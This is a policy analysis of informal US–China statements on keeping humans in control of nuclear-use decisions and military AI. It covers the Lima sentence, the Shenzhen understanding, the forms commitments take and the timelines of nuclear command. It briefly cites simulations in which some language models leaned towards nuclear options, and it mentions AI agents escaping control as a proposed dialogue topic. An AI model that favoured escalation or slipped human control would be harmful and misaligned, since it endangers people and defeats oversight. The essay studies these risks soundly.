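# Informal US–China commitments on AI and nuclear command, and whether they last

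## Nuclear command, AI and promises that are not treaties

The United States and China have no treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear forces, only a small set of statements by their leaders. In the Lima statement of 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. BusinessLIVE (2024) described the statement as the first step of its kind between the two countries. Two years later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported the Shenzhen understanding, in which Xi and President Donald Trump agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

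Neither government can inspect the other's command system to check compliance with this one-sentence promise. Biden has already left office, and it is unclear whether the promise will outlast the leaders who made it.

One informal nuclear pledge has lasted, at least as a form of words. In Geneva in November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed the sentence in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, long after the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. Mint, in *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* (2026), credits the original declaration with helping to prepare the ground for the US–Soviet missile treaties of 1987 and 1991. But Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, points out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, had already said much the same in January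 2022. Within eight weeks of that statement, Russia had invaded Ukraine and Putin had ordered his nuclear forces onto a higher alert. The sentence has probably lasted partly because it forbids no particular act, whereas a promise about who decides on nuclear use is narrower and a state can break it.

### What nuclear command does and why AI matters to it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, sensors, computers and links through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends orders. Satellites and radars pick up a launch. Officers at command posts judge whether the signal is real and how large the attack is. The political leader chooses a response, and communication links carry a coded order to crews in silos, submarines and aircraft, who must tell a genuine order from a false one. An intercontinental missile takes roughly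 half an hour to arrive, so all of this may have to happen in less time. The system must deliver orders even while under attack and prevent any weapon from being used without an order.

Much of that work is sorting data under time pressure, which is why AI appeals to both militaries. Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, which is in charge of US nuclear forces, wants AI to help fuse data from space-based sensors and spot patterns that leaders may have missed, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He adds that AI will not replace humans in key decisions. The fullest public survey of the Chinese side is Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). China appears to be building a layered warning network of over-the-horizon radars and satellites, and AI would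 help its officers sift the data. Some Chinese scholars expect this to reduce tensions. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University argued that when rivals cannot guess each other's intentions, better reconnaissance gives their leaders more credible information.

The same Tsinghua report also described the fear that if AI lets the United States find and track mobile missile launchers, China could no longer be sure that enough of them would survive to strike back. Its leaders would then feel pressure to fire first, or to rush unsafe systems into service to restore the balance. Other Chinese experts whom Saalman cites worry that commanders would doubt an AI system inside nuclear control when they most needed it, because nobody can see how it reached its output.

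American concerns are similar. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI may feed skewed or invented intelligence into early warning. It also cites research in which some large language models, including China's DeepSeek, leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises. Those simulations are weak evidence about real command systems, because a chatbot playing a president does a very different task from software that filters radar returns. They are more relevant to planning tools that propose courses of action.

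How far either country has integrated AI into nuclear command is largely secret. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) consider it clear that AI already contributes to many nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. They report a general assumption that it is used mainly for support work such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and not for targeting, crisis advice or launch authority. If that is right, the promise of human control chiefly concerns systems that neither side has yet fielded.

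### Two unequal arsenals and no treaty

The US nuclear stockpile is about six times the size of China's. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally by the Federation of American Scientists with a table for 2026, estimates that the US military has about 3,700 warheads, 1,770 of them deployed. Retired warheads awaiting dismantlement bring the US total to 5,042. The tally and the SIPRI chapter both estimate that China had about 620 warheads at the start of 2026. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the number at about 600 in July, with more in production. Largely the same analysts produced all three estimates, so the lower figure probably reflects uncertainty rather than a cut. The Pentagon projects that China will have about 1,000 warheads by 2030.

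The two forces differ even more in readiness than in size. Kristensen and Korda think that China may have deployed up to 34 warheads and keeps the great majority in storage, apart from their missiles. This gives Chinese leaders time, because crews would have to fit the warheads before a launch. That practice may be changing. The US Defense Department assessed in 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into new silo fields. Nobody outside China has confirmed that any of them carries a nuclear warhead, and China's early-warning system is still under development. A force with armed silos and good warning could launch while enemy missiles were still in the air. Its leaders would have less time to decide, which would strengthen the case for letting software do more of the work leading up to a decision.

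No treaty now limits the strategic forces of the United States or China. New START, which Washington and Moscow signed in 2010, capped each of them at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections had stopped with the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, according to Ynetnews' *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026). In 2023 Russia also halted the required data exchanges, although both sides said they still observed the numerical limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). For its last three years, even this treaty was therefore close to a promise based on trust, although satellites could still count silos and bombers.

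Moscow and Washington have since tried looser arrangements. Russia said it would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did, but Lewis reports that Washington never formally answered. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

No treaty between Washington and Beijing has ever limited nuclear arms. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, complained that New START had covered "exactly zero" Chinese weapons. Beijing rejects three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the US and Russia, according to The Korea Times's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China had ruled out even discussing the size of its arsenal before Trump and Xi met in May 2026, according to Chatham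 House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026). The Chatham House comment proposed that the two could still make progress on AI, starting by reaffirming the Lima statement.

The Arms Control Association, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, puts part of the blame on the Trump administration for failing to engage constructively with either Beijing or Moscow after February. The Shenzhen declaration promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Gulf News, in *'No winners in nuclear war'*, found no deadline or negotiating format in it. The sentence about human control is thus one of very few joint statements the American and Chinese leaders have made about nuclear weapons.

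### From ratified treaty to television interview

Governments can make the same commitment in several forms. The form determines who must approve it and what a later government must do to abandon it.

| Form | Who approves it in the United States | Who approves it in China | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president, after two thirds of the senators present consent | The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on ratification | The term runs out, or a party withdraws under the treaty's own rules, usually after notice |
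| Executive agreement | The president, alone or with authority from Congress | Usually the State Council; the Standing Committee if the agreement is important | As with a treaty |
| Joint communiqué | The president or his officials, without a vote | The top leadership, without a vote | No set procedure: a government disowns it or stops applying it |
| Parallel readouts | The White House approves its own text only | The foreign ministry or state media issue China's text only | A government drops the point or words it differently next time |
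| Oral assurance | The official who speaks, with or without clearance | The official who speaks, with or without clearance | The speaker or a successor denies it, or nobody mentions it again |

US law distinguishes treaties from executive agreements, but international law treats both as binding. Congress approved the 1972 US–Soviet Interim Agreement on strategic arms by joint resolution, for instance, while the 1963 Moscow–Washington hotline needed no vote.

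A ratified treaty can allow inspections that a political promise cannot. When START, the forerunner of New START, was about to expire at the end of 2009, US officials suggested a brief political promise to stay within its limits. The Russians refused, and Lewis gives as one reason that foreign inspectors could enter only under a ratified treaty. A treaty is much harder to make than a communiqué, but only somewhat harder for an American president to leave. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump withdrew it from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, each after six months' notice and without a Senate vote.

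A communiqué is a text that both governments have agreed and publish jointly or in matching versions. In *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, Ozimek (2026) found that the versions of the Shenzhen declaration, which had three signatories, differed mainly in the order in which they list the leaders and countries. The agreed text was not binding, and Putin told reporters afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply.

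Readouts are looser than communiqués because each government publishes its own summary of a meeting, and the other side need not have agreed to it. The Lima statement was published in readouts, but the Chinese summary echoed the American sentence, so the statement is close to a communiqué in substance. Bessent's account of Shenzhen carries less weight because it is one official's description, on television, of what two other people agreed, and it does not establish the exact wording. Congress receives reports on some non-binding texts but has no vote on them.

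A joint communiqué, or even an oral assurance, can in principle legally bind a state. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to public statements by its president and ministers that atmospheric nuclear tests would stop. In 1978, in a dispute between Greece and Turkey, it held that a joint communiqué can be a binding agreement if its terms and circumstances show that the parties meant it to be. Neither the United States nor China accepts the court's compulsory jurisdiction, and nothing in the published record suggests that either meant its words on AI to create a legal duty. Their statements are non-binding commitments, which create political expectations but could not be enforced in court.

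### Repudiation, violation and neglect

A commitment of this kind can fail in three ways, and each leaves different evidence.

Open repudiation is the easiest failure to recognise, because a government announces it. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia said it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building measures. War on the Rocks cites this as an example of how easily a state can leave a voluntary arrangement. But the other parties know who has withdrawn and when, so they can adjust, and they may also learn something about what is coming.

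In a silent violation, a government keeps affirming a commitment while breaking it, and accusations of this are hard to settle. China announced a moratorium on nuclear tests in 1996. In February 2026, DiNanno alleged that it had carried out a small explosive test on 22 June 2020 and hidden it with decoupling, a method of weakening the seismic signal. China denies the charge. The organisation that runs the test-ban treaty's worldwide monitoring network told CNN that it had identified no event that day that matched a nuclear test, Ynetnews reported. More than five years after the alleged test, outsiders still could not say who was right, even though a global network exists to detect such explosions. They would have far less evidence of a change to the software in a command bunker.

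An informal promise can end through neglect, even if nobody renounces it or cheats. Officials stop repeating it, and nobody applies it when a new system comes up for approval or a new doctrine is about to be published. A treaty like New START has an expiry date, which forces governments to decide what they want next. Because a summit promise has no such date, it can lapse without anyone deciding to end it.

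China's arms-control white paper of November 2025, a year after Lima, may be an early case of neglect. It calls for human control over all "relevant weapons systems" and does not single out nuclear ones. Saalman reads this as a return to the broader language that China used at the United Nations in 2021, and as a sign that its posture is open to change. The reading is fair, but the evidence is thin. The broader phrase does not contradict the narrower Lima wording and may well include it, and ministries like to reuse wording that their superiors have already cleared. Telling neglect from drafting habit would take a series of texts over several years, and some sign of whether the people who buy and run command systems have ever had to take the Lima commitment into account.

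## What the two governments have said, 2024 to 2026

On 14 May 2024 US and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first intergovernmental talks on AI, as Biden and Xi had agreed at their summit in Woodside, California, the previous November. The National Security Council and the State Department sent the American delegation, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese one. The meeting produced no shared text. The Americans reported afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese reported that they had objected to US restrictions on their AI industry. Neither side announced a second round.

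Earlier that month, Paul Dean, an arms-control official at the State Department, had already called on China and Russia to match a 2022 commitment by the United States, Britain and France. Those three countries had promised to keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

Officials used much the same words in the "Blueprint for Action", adopted in Seoul in September 2024 at a summit on military AI with nearly 100 countries present. China took part but did not sign, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). It may have disliked the scope, because "informing" a nuclear decision includes satellites, radars and the software that sorts their data, the part of its command system that China appears to be building up with AI in mind. China is unlikely to have feared legal consequences,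 since the blueprint was not binding and set no penalties.

### The Lima sentence

Two months later, at a meeting in Lima, Xi accepted a shorter statement. According to the White House readout, he and Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's foreign ministry also reported this as an affirmation by both presidents. This affects the statement's weight, because later Chinese readouts attribute the words on human control to Xi alone.

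The sentence does not contain the words "artificial intelligence" and is tied to the subject only by its place in the readout, between a sentence on AI safety and one on military AI. It affirms a need, which is weaker than promising an act, and neither leader committed to doing or refraining from anything specific. In November 2024, the two leaders affirmed human control only for nuclear weapons. They were more cautious about military AI in general, stressing only the need to weigh the risks and develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner".

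The Lima wording is also much narrower than the Seoul wording. The Seoul blueprint covers AI systems that inform a nuclear decision, such as one that classifies a radar track as an incoming missile, and systems that help execute it, such as one that retargets missiles after the order. Under the Lima wording, a government could use software for both jobs and still claim that a person had made the decision.

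Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the sentence to reporters as an agreement, a stronger word than the one in the readout. In the White House transcript, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), a reporter asked how imminent the threat was. Sullivan did not believe that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to a machine. He worried that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with strong AI industries might fail to agree on "basically anything" in either field. "You need to start somewhere", he said, and human control was a straightforward proposition to start from. He hoped to build on it in AI safety and in nuclear risk reduction, by which he meant practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. He distinguished risk reduction from arms control, which deals with how many weapons a state has and where it puts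 them. He declined to predict that any further step would follow.

Another reporter pointed out that China had refused to sign in Seoul only weeks before, and asked what had changed. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing, and noted only that the two sides now had an agreement they had not had at Woodside. The narrower wording probably explains much of the change. China could affirm the Lima sentence without conceding anything about early warning, and could do so as one of two great powers instead of adding its name to a text that repeated a Western formula. The timing also made it easier to agree, because Biden had nine weeks left in office and any awkward follow-up would fall to someone else.

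### Busan and Beijing

At the same briefing a reporter asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the AI agreement. "No, obviously not," he answered.

Trump and Xi next met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) presented the result as a trade deal. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* lists the two sides' many promises, from soybeans and sorghum to rare earths, fentanyl precursors and shipbuilding. None concerns AI or nuclear weapons. According to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a comment by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler published by the Washington think tank CNAS, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation, but the two sides did not discuss it in depth and held no talks afterwards.

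Stokes and Remler published their comment in May 2026, shortly before Trump flew to Beijing. They urged him to reaffirm human control over nuclear use and to pass the subject down to experts who could work out what it meant in practice. Their account of Lima was stronger than the carefully worded original. They wrote that Xi had agreed to ensure that humans would "always make the final decision" on nuclear weapons, but the original did not include the words "always" or "final", or any agreement by Xi to ensure this.

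Trump did not take the advice in any text his government published. The White House's fact sheet on the Beijing summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI, and its nuclear items are about Iran and North Korea. The Chinese texts do not mention AI either. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gave most space to a new slogan, "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Arms-control specialists use "strategic stability" for a nuclear balance in which neither side gains by striking first. Xi defined it as cooperation, limited competition, manageable differences and lasting peace, and did not mention nuclear forces. Foreign Minister Wang Yi expanded on the slogan the next day in the ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S.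 Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). He touched on Taiwan, trade, students, Ukraine and Iran, but not AI or nuclear command.

Yet the two presidents had talked about AI. On 19 May, five days after the talks, a Chinese spokesman disclosed that they had agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* confirms that neither readout explicitly mentioned technology competition, although the leaders had lightly discussed AI. Because the readouts left out an agreement on AI, the leaders may also have raised the Lima sentence without it appearing in a summit text. Its absence shows only that neither government chose to publicise it that week.

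### September 2026: AI or super intelligence

Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced the first written commitments on AI between the two governments since Lima. The White House issued its own list in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). People's Daily published the official Chinese list a day later in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

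On AI, the two lists match almost word for word. In the American text, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI". In the Chinese text, they agreed to establish an "AI Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to AI". Both texts also include a communication channel for incidents, again using "SI" in the American text and "AI" in the Chinese. The timing of the next exchange differs slightly, with the White House expecting it "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026".

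The rest of the two lists shows the same pattern, so officials must have compared drafts. Both repeat the slogan from May and end it with "on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The American fact sheet in May had only "fairness and reciprocity", so "respect" is an addition that Washington accepted over the summer. Both sides also declare, in the same words, that no country or institution can be allowed to charge tolls on international waterways. They used different wording where they disagreed, as on Iran. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a reprint of the American text, has the leaders agreeing that Iran "can never have a nuclear weapon", while the Chinese list has them agreeing that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one. The lists are still parallel readouts, but where their wording matches they come close to a communiqué.

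Neither list contains a sentence on human control over nuclear use. Either at least one side did not want the sentence, or neither side thought to ask for it. Haste is an unlikely explanation, because officials had worked closely on the wording.

The governments also differed over what they had agreed to call the technology. According to the American text, the two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump told reporters he likes the term because "artificial" suggests that the intelligence is fake. The Chinese list has no such item and uses "AI" throughout. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported in *Пекин коментира американските изявления относно бъдещето на изкуствения интелект* that a Chinese spokesman, asked about the American version, said China attached importance to the US position and respected its wording. The reply politely avoided adopting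 the American term.

The name makes no difference for now, because the Trump administration uses the two terms as synonyms. But AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses people in almost every field, and a program that filters radar returns is nowhere near that. A future administration that wanted to narrow a promise about SI could read the term literally and exclude such programs.

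China's commerce ministry said the AI dialogue sits under the trade and economic talks that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent lead, and that the two had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Diplomats and security officials had handled the subject in Geneva, and the change helps to explain the topics Bessent suggested for later rounds. These included AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, which reports the list, does not mention nuclear command.

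Xi told Trump in Washington on 24 September that "AI must be kept under human control", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). The remark comes among others about serving humanity and preventing misuse, and the ministry attributes it to Xi without any sign that Trump agreed. Despite the similar wording, it is broader than the two leaders' Lima sentence, which was about who decides on nuclear weapons. Xi was talking about AI in general, as Chinese officials have long done at the United Nations.

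A few days later, a journalist suggested to Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, that an AI dialogue with an incident channel looked more like the limited American approach than like China's broad multilateral one. Guo answered that China had always wanted the UN to be the main channel and was also willing to talk to Washington, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路*. On 23 October, Wang Yi again called for AI development to remain under human control and for "globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

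Trump's public statements that week were different. Before the summit, he posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he told reporters afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American technology to a rival it was beating. These remarks suggest that he had little interest in the general declarations about controlling AI that Xi was offering, though they do not contradict human control over nuclear weapons.

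### Shenzhen: two accounts of one conversation

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which he ranked among the main achievements of the trip. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he described it in three different ways during the interview: that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

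Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave a different account. In its report, which Global Times (2026) relayed, Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". He had used similar words in September, and both statements were his alone. The report does not mention military decisions or nuclear weapons. It includes Trump's remarks on bilateral relations and Taiwan, but no reply to Xi on AI.

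The China newsletter Sinocism (2026) noted just after the meeting that the US had not yet issued a statement. It found little new in the Chinese readout except a plan to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship, with no details. The following week VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

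How far to believe him is a matter of judgement. In his favour, he leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so he knew something about the subject. His claim is also plausible because both armed forces say that people will remain in charge of important decisions. And the Beijing summit in May had shown that both governments can leave a real agreement out of their readouts.

But in May China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement itself within days, and the Chinese account of Shenzhen does not confirm one. The September fact sheet is also a reason for caution, because in it the White House claimed an agreement on the term "super intelligence" when its own evidence showed only that Beijing had declined to dispute the term. Something similar may have happened in Shenzhen. If Xi said that AI must always remain under human control and Trump nodded, an official eager to report results could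 have described the exchange as an agreement about military operations without inventing anything. That is conjecture, but it would reconcile the two accounts. It seems safe to say at least that the leaders discussed keeping people in control of AI, and that one government believes, or wants others to believe, that this included its use in war.

### "Any military decisions" and "major military actions"

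Even if Bessent's report is accurate in spirit, his three sentences describe different promises.

| Text | What people must keep | Over what | In whose name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Control and involvement | All actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Its signatories, without China |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Both presidents, in both readouts |
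| Chinese readout, September 2026 | Control | AI in general | Xi |
| Bessent, first version | Involvement | Any military decision that SI makes | Both presidents, by his account |
| Bessent, second version | Enough of a part that SI is not autonomous | Major military actions | Both presidents, by his account |
| Bessent, third version | Involvement | The launch of a major military operation | Both presidents, by his account |
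| Xinhua report, November 2026 | Control | AI in general | Xi |

Neither government can have meant "any military decisions" literally, because the phrase would cover even software that reorders spare parts or chooses which radio frequency to jam. Some warships carry guns with an automatic mode that fires on incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. If such a system counts as SI, both navies would be breaking the understanding whenever they switched it on.

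The phrase "major military actions" excludes the spare parts and probably the ship's gun, but it doesn't define "major". A commander might measure it by the number of troops, the number of likely deaths, or the risk of starting a war, and these measures can conflict. A single drone sinking a patrol boat in the Taiwan Strait would be a small action by the first two measures, but it could start a war.

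Bessent's third version is the narrowest, because it applies only to the start of an operation. A president could approve an air campaign and then let software choose the targets for a month without breaking the promise, because a human was involved in the launch. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to settle which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. Neither government has publicly explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored.

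The first two versions cover nuclear use, since almost anyone would call a nuclear strike a major military action. The third is less clear once a war has begun, because a nuclear strike might then count as a step within an operation that a person launched weeks earlier. That reading is strained, but naming nuclear weapons in the text would have ruled it out.

The difference between "control" and "involved" matters more. At Lima the presidents spoke of human control, while Bessent spoke of a human being involved. An officer who has ninety seconds to approve a machine's recommendation, and who has never seen the machine fail in an exercise, is involved in the decision, but it is doubtful that he controls it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come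 to rely on what the machine recommends. He added that China's armed forces want AI in order to decide faster than their opponents. The Shenzhen understanding extends to conventional war, which Lima barely touched, but it requires less of the human when nuclear weapons are at stake.

### Has the Trump administration repeated the Lima sentence?

It has not done so in any of its known summit texts. The sentence does not appear in the outcomes listed after Busan or in the fact sheets on Beijing and Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in his interview about Shenzhen. American officials have made compatible statements at home. The head of US Strategic Command, for example, insists that AI will not replace humans in key decisions. But he was describing how he intends to run his own forces, and he can change that without breaking a promise to anyone. An official may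 have repeated the sentence to a Chinese counterpart in private, or in a less prominent setting.

China has not kept repeating the Lima statement either. Its arms-control white paper of November 2025 used broader language about weapons systems in general, and Xi's remarks in Washington and Shenzhen were broader still. Neither government has renounced the statement, but China now speaks of human control of all AI, and the United States of a human role in major operations. The only thing these formulas clearly share is the word "human". Both can be read to include a human decision on nuclear use, but neither mentions it explicitly.

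These omissions look like the early stage of neglect, although two years and a handful of texts are limited evidence. Each omission has a possible innocent explanation. Busan was about trade. In Beijing the two sides may have wanted to keep a modest AI agreement quiet until they had worked out a format. Trump has little reason to advertise a Biden achievement. Taken together, though, these explanations imply that something else mattered more at four successive meetings.

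### Does repetition in larger groups help?

Diplomats often try to protect a fragile promise between two states by getting other states to repeat it. This is reasonable because more governments then remember the promise, more of them can complain if it is broken, and a new leader finds it harder to treat it as a predecessor's private commitment.

The pledge that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought is the natural test of whether informal commitments last, because it has gone through every stage, from one leader's statement to repeated joint ones. Reagan used it on his own before the Geneva summit, including in the 1984 State of the Union address that Ozimek recalls. Since then, groups of two, five and then three governments have adopted it jointly. Repetition has clearly preserved the wording. Trump, Xi and Putin could agree on the sentence within a short summit because each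 of their governments had already approved it.

The Shenzhen text leaves out the promises that accompanied the old pledge in January 2022. Countercurrents' *Five Nuclear-Weapon States Issue A Joint Statement* (2022) has the full text of the earlier version, in which the five powers also promised to strengthen their measures against unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons, stressed the importance of complying with existing arms-control agreements, and reaffirmed that none of their weapons were targeted at each other or at anyone else. Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) reproduces the Shenzhen text, which has two sentences on nuclear weapons. One repeats the pledge and the other announces a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. A short declaration that also had to cover UN reform, refined petroleum and the International Criminal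 Court could not include everything, and leaving out a promise does not cancel it. Still, the declaration kept the most general sentence and omitted those that required something specific of a government.

Human control over nuclear use would have fitted well in that declaration. Sullivan had called it a foundation for reducing nuclear risks, which was the subject of the dialogue that the three leaders announced. Officials had matched the published versions almost word for word, yet they left human control out. Russia may be the reason, since Putin had taken no part in the Lima statement and a three-way text needed his consent. If so, the omission shows a drawback of including more governments, because each one can veto clauses it dislikes.

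China refused to sign the multilateral blueprint in Seoul, then agreed to a bilateral text with Biden two months later. This also suggests that a bilateral promise does not depend on first winning support in a large forum. The smaller setting allowed narrower wording, which only one other government had to approve.

The Lima statement might still benefit from repetition, but only if governments repeated its actual content. China says it wants global rules and prefers to make them through the UN, so it could sponsor such a text there without giving up much. But the wording could broaden to human control of AI in general, which every government can support without changing its nuclear command system.

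## What human control over nuclear use covers and what it leaves out

The Lima sentence applies to "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which is one step in a chain of about eight. By the time a leader decides, sensors, software and several layers of officers have shaped what he knows and which choices he sees.

US doctrine distinguishes the nuclear decision from the apparatus around it, though people often confuse the two terms. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* defines nuclear command and control (NC2) as the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. NC3 is the wider apparatus that brings him information and carries his orders. The Lima sentence concerns NC2, while nearly every use of AI that the two militaries discuss belongs to NC3.

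### From sensor to launch

In the United States, if crews at the warning centres think an attack may be real, senior officers open a conference call with the president and his advisers, and a commander sets out responses prepared in advance. The president has sole authority to order nuclear use and may ignore their advice. He identifies himself with a code, and launch crews check the order against their own codes before they launch.

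China publishes far less about its nuclear chain of command. Saalman's account is an outside reconstruction, based mainly on a study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre. The study places nuclear authority in the Central Military Commission (CMC), the body under Xi that commands the armed forces. The commission would send out its decisions from a joint operations centre in Beijing. In a nuclear campaign, the order would probably go straight to the launch units, skipping the joint headquarters in between. Command posts in the regional theatres would collect and analyse the warning data.

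| Step | What people do | What AI could do | Does the Lima wording apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Operators watch satellite and radar data | Filter the data and flag launches | No |
| Warning assessment | Duty officers judge whether an attack is real | Put a probability on it | No |
| Conference | Officers brief the leader | Draft the briefing | No |
| Options | Commanders propose responses | Generate or rank them | No |
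| Decision | The president or the CMC chooses | Recommend a choice, or make it | Yes, if AI makes the choice |
| Authentication | Officers check that the order is genuine | Check codes or recognise a voice | By implication |
| Transmission | Officers send the order | Route it around damaged links | Only if AI could originate an order |
| Launch | Crews check the order and fire | Retarget missiles or run the countdown | Only if AI could fire without an order |

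The wording clearly rules out software that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons. By implication, it also rules out software that could invent an order, accept a forged one or fire without one, because then no authorised person would have made the decision. A government could hand the first four steps entirely to AI without breaching the sentence's literal wording. Three weeks after Lima, Saltini and Pan (2024) argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that managing these risks takes more than a "human in the loop", the usual phrase for a system that cannot act until a person approves.

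### Thirty minutes, minus twenty

A person can control a decision only if they have time to doubt what they are told. The Arms Control Association puts that time at "mere minutes" in a launch on warning, when a country fires its missiles before the incoming warheads land.

The rough sum below shows why. Two of its figures are estimates by the late Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command. He put the duty crew's first assessment at about three minutes, and the time from a president's order to the launch of land-based missiles at about five. The detection time is typical of infrared satellites. The other three figures are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a president who is awake and easy to reach.

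| Step | Minutes used | Minutes left of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 29 |
| The duty crew makes a first assessment | 3 | 26 |
| Officers reach the president and describe the attack (assumption) | 5 | 21 |
| A commander explains the options (assumption) | 3 | 18 |
| Officers authenticate and send the order, and crews launch | 5 | 13 |
| Margin for the missiles to get away before warheads arrive (assumption) | 3 | 10 |

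The president has about ten minutes to decide whether and how to respond. If he spends half of that time on those questions, five minutes remain for him to ask why the software rates the attack as real and for someone to find an answer in the raw data. Blair thought the briefing on options could take as little as 30 seconds, which would leave the president more time to decide but with a poorer understanding of his choices. A missile from a submarine close to the coast could arrive in perhaps 15 minutes, which is too short for all the same steps, so officers would have to shorten or skip some of them.

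Supporters of AI in early warning can use the same table. If software cut a minute from the assessment and two from the briefing, the president would have thirteen minutes instead of ten. That would be a benefit if the extra time went to the president, nobody used it to justify a faster launch procedure, and the new assessment was at least as good as the one it replaced.

The ten-minute limit also depends on policy. A president has to hurry only if he wants to fire the silo-based missiles before they are destroyed. US submarines at sea would survive, so he could wait until the first impact, or for days. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, so it will face little time pressure unless it arms its new silos and plans to launch on warning. A promise about launch policy might therefore do more for human control than one about software.

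### What the two militaries do with AI now

General Anthony Cotton, who led US Strategic Command before Correll, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", Saalman reports. He saw opportunities to bring machine learning into the "nuclear systems architecture". He also repeated a commitment from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, that the United States will keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use.

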